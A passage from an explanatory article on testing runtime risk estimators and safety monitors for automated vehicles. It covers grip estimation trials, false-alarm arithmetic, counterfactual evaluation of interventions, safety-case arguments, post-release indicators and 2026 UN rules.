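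4. Provoke the event without telling the estimator what is wrong.
5. Measure the result with separate instruments and subtract the prediction.

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault. Sending the monitor a message that a brake circuit has failed tests only its response, whereas closing a valve in the circuit also tests whether the monitor detects the fault.

Suppose the estimator overlooks the fault and predicts braking at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, which gives a stopping distance of 31 m. The damaged brakes achieve only 3 m/s², so the car needs 39 m. The estimate is 8 m too short, and the car would still be travelling at 25 km/h when it hit a dummy 31 m away.

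The test stops must be consistent to be comparable. *Comparative analysis of methods to estimate the tire/road friction coefficient* (2019) sets out a protocol based on the braking-test standards ISO 21994 and SAE J2505. Testers condition the tyres and brakes beforehand, then apply the brakes rapidly and hold them until the vehicle stops, without large steering corrections. They must also ensure that repeated braking does not change the road surface.

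### Why errors on the unsafe side need their own figure

A small average error doesn't rule out dangerous cases. If four stops end 1 m earlier than predicted and a fifth ends 4 m later, the average error is zero, but the fifth car may have hit somebody. If the system underestimates the brakes, the car drives more slowly than it needs to.

Even a small overestimate can lead to a substantial impact. If an obstacle stands exactly where the car expects to stop, and the delay is as predicted, the impact speed is

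v · √(1 − μ_actual / μ_predicted)

where v is the speed before braking and μ is the coefficient of friction. Overestimating grip by 6% leaves the car with about a quarter of its original speed.

Engineers can therefore report how often the car needed more distance than predicted, and by how much. As in trials of a fallback, they need 299 stops without an overrun to show with 95% confidence that the car will stop within the predicted distance at least 99% of the time. They need fewer stops if they assume a distribution for the errors, but errors caused by a rare fault, such as overheated brakes, may not follow that distribution.

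### Published tests of grip estimation

*Development of a Methodology Used to Predict the Wheel–Surface Friction Coefficient* (2025), from the Russian vehicle institute NAMI, reports 72 emergency stops used to test a grip estimator. The estimator used signals such as temperature, rain, wiper setting, whether the antilock brakes had activated earlier and how visible the lane markings were. The researchers compared its predictions with the grip calculated from the measured deceleration. The largest errors were 6.4% on dry asphalt, 8.4% on wet asphalt and 10% on wet basalt, which stood in for packed snow.

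Even errors this small can cause a collision when the prediction is too high, as 14 of the 27 predictions on dry asphalt were. In the worst case, at 60 km/h, the estimator predicted 0.83 and the car achieved 0.78. By the formula above, the car would have reached its predicted stopping point at about 15 km/h and hit any obstacle there.

The dry runs are also weak evidence of the estimator's skill. Always guessing 0.78, the average of the measured values, would have given a slightly smaller average error than the estimator did (0.023 against 0.026). An estimator is useful if it recognises a change of surface, and the basalt runs did not test whether this one can recognise snow. In those runs, the researchers fed the estimator sensor values typical of winter driving while the car braked on wet basalt. The result shows only that the value the estimator assigns to packed snow is close to the grip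 of wet basalt. The researchers plan tests on real ice and snow.

Other estimators infer grip from how the tyres respond. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) reports accurate estimates in simulation on perfectly flat ground, using deliberately hard manoeuvres. It predicts worse performance in natural driving, which is usually what a car would be doing before a pedestrian steps out.

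Testers also need to know the true grip. In *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025), researchers measured it by pulling a one-tenth-scale car with a force gauge until it slipped, 45 times in all. Hjort, Bruzelius and Kharrazi write in *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values* that such reference data are sparse for full-size cars on natural roads. They convert readings from standard road-monitoring equipment into the grip a particular car tyre would have.

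### Emergency stops and swerves

A correct grip value still does not guarantee a correct stopping distance. *OSC2Runner* (2026) compared simulated stops from 80 km/h in CARLA with the formula v²/2a, using the peak deceleration for a. On a dry road, the formula gave 20.6 m, but the car needed 28.3 m. On a wet road, the formula gave 70.5 m, but the car needed 125.4 m, which corresponds to an average deceleration of 2.0 m/s² rather than the peak of 3.5 m/s². An estimator that uses the peak value would also underestimate the stopping distance.

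*Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) shows the benefit of knowing grip in advance. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the simulated car could not reach the deceleration its emergency braking system requested. It still avoided the collision because it started braking 44 m before the collision point instead of 34 m. The system received the friction value as an input, so the test did not cover errors in estimating it.

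Both tests worsen road conditions without introducing a vehicle fault. Brake faults need separate trials because they can delay the build-up of braking force as well as limit its maximum. Steering faults also need separate trials because they can prevent the vehicle from steering away from a hazard when braking would not be enough.

*Development and validation of a friction estimation model for collision avoidance manoeuvres* (Kamat, 2025) compared predicted and actual manoeuvres of a Scania truck on a test track. The truck started each manoeuvre at 72 km/h on a dry, obstacle-free surface. In the combined manoeuvre, it braked to 25 km/h, released the brakes, changed lane and then braked to a stop. A professional driver and a computer script each performed this manoeuvre once.

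| Manoeuvre | Sideways error | Lengthwise error | Deceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking only, driver | 0.00 m | 0.44 m | −3.6% |
| Braking and steering, driver | 0.31 m | 9.49 m | −5.7% |
| Braking and steering, script | 0.04 m | 4.91 m | +7.7% |

The thesis gives inconsistent figures for these errors. According to its text, the truck stopped 0.2 m beyond the predicted point in the braking test and about 0.4 m beyond it when the driver also steered, whereas the table gives 9.49 m. The sideways error matters more for clearing the obstacle, and it was small with the script.

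The grip estimate settled at about 0.74 within a few seconds. A full stop from 72 km/h at that grip takes less than 3 s, so a truck would have to estimate the grip during earlier driving to choose the right manoeuvre. The tests used only dry asphalt, so they provide no evidence that the estimator would detect ice.

### Misses, false alarms and warning time

Once an estimate can trigger the brakes, engineers also have to test the decisions based on it. A miss is a hazard that the monitor doesn't respond to, and a false alarm is an unnecessary intervention. Warning time is the time between the alarm and the predicted impact. An alarm 0.3 s before impact is practically a miss if the brakes take 0.5 s to respond. Lost availability is the driving that the system gives up because of its monitor, such as time spent stopped for false alarms.

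The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common hazards are, as it does for the warning measures tested on recorded crashes. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of hazardous encounters and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. The table gives the results for a million encounters.

| Hazardous encounters | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
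| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.09% |

In the last row, the same monitor raises more than 1,000 false alarms for every genuine one. If the car has 20 such encounters an hour, it brakes needlessly every five hours. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

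How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response. Emergency braking requires strong evidence because a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Slowing by 10 km/h beside a van adds only a second or two to the trip, so it can be sensible even if somebody steps out only once in 100,000 times.

### Judging a monitor by its effect on the vehicle

In 2017, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE proposed a common framework for defining and evaluating safety supervisors, their term for monitors of this kind. It divides a supervisor into exchangeable parts, so engineers can replace one part, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the new solution more fairly with existing ones. The researchers' example was a supervisor based on ISO 22839, a standard for systems that reduce forward collisions.

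Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for monitors of learned perception. They give every outcome a safety score S and a mission score M, which reflects progress with the task. Averaged over the test cases,

- safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor);
- residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor);
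- availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

A monitor's measured performance depends heavily on whether it is scored on individual images or on what happens to the car. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car in CARLA that had to stop for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations, most with disturbed camera images, and the monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or a detected object appeared implausibly. The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of images. In the same simulations, it prevented half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%.

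The two results are compatible because each run lasted 220 images and a single false alarm ended it. At a false-alarm rate of 6.5% per image, the first false alarm would come after about 15 images on average. Guerin and colleagues also assumed that the car stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look safer than it is, and that it never set off again, which exaggerates the lost driving.

Rejecting a safe option can be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone with a failed navigation system had to choose a landing site. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when measured by the sites it rejected, but only about a third when measured by where the drone landed. If the monitor rejects the only good site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) likewise found that some monitors that did well on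 individual metrics added little to the safety of the whole system.

Later work has adopted the three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them because some perception errors are more hazardous than others. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a detector that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The detector made errors in 20% of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted range, another checked whether the image looked unusual, and a third checked whether the detector's internal signals looked unusual. The table converts their results into rejection rates.

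| Monitor | Rejected when the detector was wrong | Rejected when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Unusual image | 20% | 19% |
| Unusual internal signals | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because their safety gains nearly add up. However, the gains from monitors that rejected images at random would add up about as well. Only the third monitor clearly distinguished errors from correct detections. In a further test with slight random noise in the images, the second monitor missed no errors, but it rejected 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

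### When braking prevents the predicted crash

A successful intervention prevents the outcome that would have shown it was necessary. Suppose a car meets 1,000 situations in which it correctly estimates a 10% chance of a crash if it carries on. It brakes each time, and five crashes happen instead of 100. The estimate looks 20 times too high because only 0.5% of the situations ended in a crash. If engineers recalibrate it to 0.5%, the car may no longer brake in these situations, and most of the 95 prevented crashes would then happen.

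The system can record two estimates, one for carrying on and one for braking. The five crashes test the estimate for braking but cannot test the one for carrying on, because there would also have been few crashes if the situations had been harmless.

One remedy is to run the monitor silently, recording its alarms but not letting it brake, so that engineers can see what happens without it. On public roads, however, a human driver or an existing safety system will usually prevent the crash, which again hides what would have happened without intervention. Engineers can still check how hard the driver had to brake. The situations recorded this way may also differ from those the car would meet with the monitor active, if the monitor would have slowed the car earlier.

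Another remedy is to replay the event in simulation without the intervention. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes studies that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor to count prevented accidents and unnecessary interventions. Replaying a real event requires assumptions about what everyone would have done if the car had not braked. If the simulated pedestrian walks on but the real one would have stepped back, the monitor gets credit for preventing a crash that would not have happened.

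Simply repeating a simulation with the monitor switched on can also mislead. An early false alarm may slow the car so that it never reaches the hazard, and the engineers cannot tell whether the monitor would have detected it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, avoided this in three steps:

1. They drove a simulated car without the monitor and recorded its actions.
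2. They replayed each run with the monitor recording alarms silently.
3. If the original run ended in a crash, they let the monitor brake in the last 2 s.

This isolates the monitor's ability to prevent a particular crash. The method counts every earlier alarm as false and assumes that false alarms never cause a crash, although Terrosi and colleagues note that hard braking often leads to rear-end collisions. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4–1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.5% means 180 false alarms per hour of driving.

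Engineers can also compare versions of the system on the road, for example by randomly assigning cars a stricter or looser alarm threshold. They can then compare the groups' crash rates without working out what would otherwise have happened in each event. Both groups must drive in similar conditions, and the comparison needs a lot of driving. If one version has ten crashes per million hours and the other has five, each group needs almost 5 million hours for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Engineers are more likely to compare two plausible settings than to switch the monitor off for one group, because withholding a monitor that probably saves lives would be hard to justify.

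### Why each software version needs a new test

A monitor's success rate depends on the system it supervises. Terrosi and colleagues tested the same monitor on a driving network at five successive stages of training, using 2,400 scenarios per stage. They define coverage as the share of the network's crashes that the monitor prevents. The table compares the second and fifth stages in two traffic conditions.

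| Traffic | Stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With more vehicles, the later network crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. Across all four traffic conditions, engineers who reused the earlier coverage figure would have underestimated the later car's crash rate by 39%.

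These simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, so the figures do not carry over to real vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect can occur. Because it can, multiplying a new controller's hazard rate by an old monitor's failure rate is not valid without testing the two together.

### Trials with fallback drivers

If controllability depends on a person taking over, the trial has to include people. Engineers let participants use the automation until they stop watching the road closely, then inject a fault or ask them to take over. The engineers record when each driver looks up, touches the controls and regains stable control, and whether the driver avoids the hazard. If the estimator gives distracted drivers a 60% chance of success, about 60% of them should succeed.

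Testing drivers in a simulator is safe, but participants know they cannot be hurt. A track trial with a foam obstacle feels more real but limits the speeds and faults that engineers can use. In either setting, only a participant's first event is a real surprise, so testing one driver 30 times cannot replace testing 30 drivers. The results are also imprecise. If 24 of 40 distracted drivers succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 43% to 75%.

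Kamat's truck driver knew which manoeuvre to perform and when, but he did not fully release the brake before steering, despite instructions to do so. A trial with a prepared professional measures how well a person can carry out the manoeuvre, but not how long an inattentive driver takes to begin it. The studies that NHTSA's analysts cited put that time at 0.7 s to about 10 s. At 108 km/h, a car travels 21 m in 0.7 s and 300 m in 10 s.

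Improving the automation can make an earlier driver trial outdated, much as improvements lowered the monitor's coverage in the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues. If the improved car handles the easy faults itself, it hands over only the hard ones, and its drivers have had less recent practice. Trial participants who have used the system for half an hour may also be more alert than owners who have gone months without a takeover request.

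## What a safety case must show about the estimator

Engineers combine tests of an estimator with other evidence in a safety case, because the tests alone don't establish that a car is safe enough to release. Gyllenhammar and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which describes "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The top claim might be that a car is acceptably safe to drive in a certain city. Engineers divide it into smaller claims, such as that the brakes deliver the deceleration the car reports, until tests, analysis or operating data can support each one.

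How much the safety case must show about a runtime estimator depends on what the estimator may change. Suppose a fixed rule limits the car to 30 km/h beside parked vans, which keeps the collision rate below one per million passages even on a wet road. If the estimator can only lower that speed, its errors cannot push the risk above what the rule allows. If it can also raise the speed, and it misclassifies the wet road as dry, it permits 39 km/h and the rate rises to 3.4 collisions per million passages. The estimate causes these extra collisions even if the brakes and sensors all work to specification, so engineers have to assure the estimator as a safety function.

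### The 2025 argument goal by goal

In 2025, Gyllenhammar and colleagues published a safety argument for a car that uses precautionary safety, which limits speed so that calculated injury rates stay within a risk norm. The argument has 20 numbered goals, and the last column of the table lists those that they count as research gaps.

| Goals | What engineers must show | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2 | The car is acceptably safe because it meets the risk norm in operation | – |
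| G3 | The norm covers every kind of accident possible in the operational design domain | – |
| G4, G10–G14 | The car's model of its situation is reliable, including its reports on perception, sensors, brakes and steering, and the car detects anomalies | G10–G14 |
| G5, G15–G17 | The injury probabilities are correct, the resulting limits meet the norm, and the simulation tools are reliable | G15–G17 |
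| G6 | The limits enter the situation model correctly | G6 |
| G7 | The car drives within the limits | G7 |
| G8, G18–G20 | The models fit the current domain, fleet data confirm or reject them, and engineers recheck them when the domain changes | G19 |
| G9 | The car stays inside its domain | – |

The top claim depends on eleven unsolved goals. Gyllenhammar and colleagues also leave the evidence at the bottom of each branch to future work, so they offer only a plan for a safety case.

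The goals for perception and capability require statistically reliable reports. A detector's estimate of the probability that it has missed someone must be calibrated, because the injury calculation uses that estimate directly. A detector that performs well on average still fails this requirement if it underestimates that probability in fog. Nobody has yet established how to design a machine-learned perception system that meets the requirement.

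The goals for injury probabilities assume that the situation models are correct, which other goals cover. They also assume that engineers have considered every adverse event that matters statistically, but no separate goal covers this. A catch-all class can complete the norm's list of accidents, but engineers can't calculate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest collecting exposure data independently of the car and studying crash statistics. However, crash statistics mostly describe human driving, so they contain few events peculiar to automated cars, such as hard braking for water spray.

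The models are valid only in the domain for which engineers checked them. When the car is about to leave that domain, it must hand over to a driver who is ready or stop safely. Gyllenhammar and colleagues accept that the car will sometimes be outside the domain without warning, and count this as a residual risk that should decrease with experience.

### A simple last layer beneath the estimator

Integrity levels such as ASIL prescribe measures against hardware and software faults. Schneider and colleagues consider these measures very effective against such faults, but leave open whether equally effective ones exist for AI-based risk models. A risk estimator helps define which behaviour is safe, and this definition can be wrong without any programming error if the estimator was trained on unrepresentative traffic.

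*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on an expert seminar that discussed why learned models are hard to assure. Engineers use fault models to decide what to control and test in conventional hardware and software. They have no comparable theory for learned models, so they rely on test results alone. Some participants expected that, for the foreseeable future, engineers would have to establish integrity through experiments rather than a rigorous development process.

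Schneider and colleagues give the safety responsibility to a conventionally engineered last layer of defence beneath the estimator. How much responsibility this layer can bear depends on what it controls. If it caps the speed at 30 km/h beside every van, it protects against a wrong estimate but removes the benefit of a correct one. If it only brakes for pedestrians in the road, it leaves the choice of speed to the estimator. At 50 km/h on a wet road, the car would hit 70% of the pedestrians who step out, even with perfect emergency braking.

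A looser cap of 40 km/h is a compromise. It keeps the collision rate on the wet road to at most 3.7 per million passages however wrong the speed estimate is, provided pedestrians step out no more often than assumed. The safety case then has to rely on the estimator only to bring the rate from 3.7 down to the accepted one per million. Participants in the seminar saw the same trade-off, noting that safeguarding learned components with conventional ones builds confidence but gives up much of the advantage of using learned components.

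### When both layers share the same perception

Schneider and colleagues' architecture uses one perception block for both the normal driving function and risk management. If the last layer uses the same block, no layer will respond to a pedestrian that the block misses. For example, if perception misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and each layer fails to respond correctly to one in 100 of the pedestrians reported to it, adding layers cannot reduce the overall failure rate below one in 1,000.

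| Arrangement | Pedestrians left unprotected |
|---|---|
| No last layer | 1 in 91 |
| Last layer with the same perception | 1 in 910 |
| Last layer with the same perception and no other faults | 1 in 1,000 |
| Last layer with independent perception | 1 in 8,300 |

A last layer that shares perception is still worthwhile, because it catches most planning errors and so cuts the number of unprotected pedestrians to a tenth. But improving that layer further achieves almost nothing, because it can't protect the pedestrians whom perception misses.

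Separate sensors help only if they fail in different circumstances. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn against claiming diversity without proof that the components are dissimilar enough. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than that takes about three million recorded pedestrians without a joint miss. The seminar also considered a checker that compares the combined perception output with the raw sensor data. It would find a pedestrian who was lost when the software merged the data, but not one whom no sensor registered. A speed cap based on a map doesn't depend on detection, so it would limit the impact speed even if every sensor missed the pedestrian.

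The layers will also disagree at times, and the seminar left open how the system should decide which one to follow. If it always follows the more cautious layer, it responds to the false alarms of both.

### Monitoring after release

Engineers monitor a released system with safety performance indicators. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), an indicator consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and an amount of exposure, for example at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count events that precede them, such as near misses.

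The most useful leading indicators for a risk estimator check its inputs. Suppose pedestrians begin to step out from behind vans at twice the rate used in the model. In a million passages at 30 km/h on wet roads, engineers should then expect about two collisions instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. They should also expect about 20 pedestrians to step out instead of 10. At the old rate, the chance of seeing 20 or more would be only 0.3%, so counting these pedestrians reveals the change much sooner than counting collisions.

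General traffic indicators are less specific. GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of UN documents on vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission test from October 2026 on SHRP2 recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. These results don't show that either indicator can predict a crash rate or reveal a wrong figure in a risk model.

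Denney and Pai distinguish environment drift, in which conditions outside the system change, from practical drift, in which people gradually relax safeguards to improve performance. The absence of accidents hides the growing risk in practical drift. They warn that trading safety against performance at runtime can start practical drift, and hold that a safety case should always cover the worst credible effects. This is a direct objection to relaxing worst-case limits, though it applies less to a car that raises its speed under a rule approved in advance than to a company that loosens the rule after every uneventful month.

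### An aircraft that taxis by itself

Denney and Pai illustrate monitoring with invented numbers for an aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. Five safeguards are meant to keep the aircraft from running off the side of the runway. One of them, perception failover, is supposed to disengage the network when it can no longer detect the centreline markings. In the scenario, the aircraft is taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk.

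1. In 32 flight tests before release, the failover worked 24 times, or 75%.
2. To speed up runway traffic, the operator lets the aircraft stray farther before the failover acts. By the original requirement, it now fails in four of ten operations.
3. A Bayesian update combines the old and new results: (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%.
4. The same data raise the estimated frequency of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%.
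5. Both figures enter a bow-tie model, and the calculated overrun probability rises from 16 to 24 per million operations, a factor of 1.49.

The risk class stays "low", so an engineer who looked only at the class would miss the increase. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches 240 per million and exceeds the accepted level, even though no aircraft has left the runway. The method works only if the indicator keeps counting violations of the original requirement, because an indicator rewritten to match the relaxed safeguard would not show the drift.

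The estimate also responds too slowly to change. If markings were really obscured in 5% of operations, the probability of four or more cases in ten would be about one in 1,000. Something has evidently changed, but the estimate rises only to 6.7% because the earlier data count as 200 operations. The alarm threshold, by contrast, is too sensitive. It allows two failures in ten operations, and a failover that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that in 47% of such periods. Engineers therefore need to monitor over longer periods and check that the old model still fits new data before averaging them with the earlier data.

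Denney and Pai also count all six operations without a failure as successes, although their update includes only four occasions when the markings were obscured. Counting only those four would put the failover's success rate at 67%, and the risk from obscured markings would rise by 78% instead of 52%.

### Updating the risk model

When monitoring reveals a wrong figure, engineers want to correct it without repeating the whole safety case. Gyllenhammar and colleagues' argument allows this by placing the situation model between perception and planning. If engineers change only the rate at which pedestrians step out, their evidence about perception stays valid as long as the interfaces between the parts also remain valid.

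However, an unchanged interface may not be enough. Suppose new data lower that rate, and the permitted speed beside vans on a wet road rises from 30 to 50 km/h. The stopping distance grows from 13 to 31 m, so the car depends on detecting pedestrians at distances that the earlier tests may barely have covered. Engineers can prevent this reliance on poorly tested distances by stating the speeds and distances for which each perception claim holds, and by blocking any update that would let the car operate outside them.

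### Standards and UN rules in late 2026

Published standards help structure a safety case but leave much of the method to manufacturers. Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that ISO/TS 5083:2025, on automated driving systems, suggests quantitative risk acceptance criteria, which give engineers a limit to compare an estimate with. Its guidance on methods is general so that it isn't too restrictive. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the development of safe machine-learned components, which may include parts of an estimator, but Gyllenhammar and colleagues still regard safety cases for complex systems with such components as an open challenge. They cite UL 4600, a framework for evaluating a whole autonomous system, for safety performance indicators.

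A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, with effect from January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One, UN Regulation No. 185, enters into force for every party to the underlying agreement that has not objected or declined to apply it on that date (United Nations notification, 2026). The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, works through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries such as the United States are expected to start a national process, after which they may decline to adopt it.

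Under the UN regulation, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. The UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft regulation set no single performance figure. A manufacturer whose car relies on a runtime risk estimate must therefore justify that estimate in the safety case, and two manufacturers could do so with different risk limits and calibration tests.

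A second phase of UN work begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its agenda includes several matters that affect estimators, among them leading indicators, the safety case, thresholds for system updates and end-to-end AI. An end-to-end system uses a single model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision. The argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues would be difficult to apply to such a system, because the argument requires a separate model of the situation whose output engineers can check.
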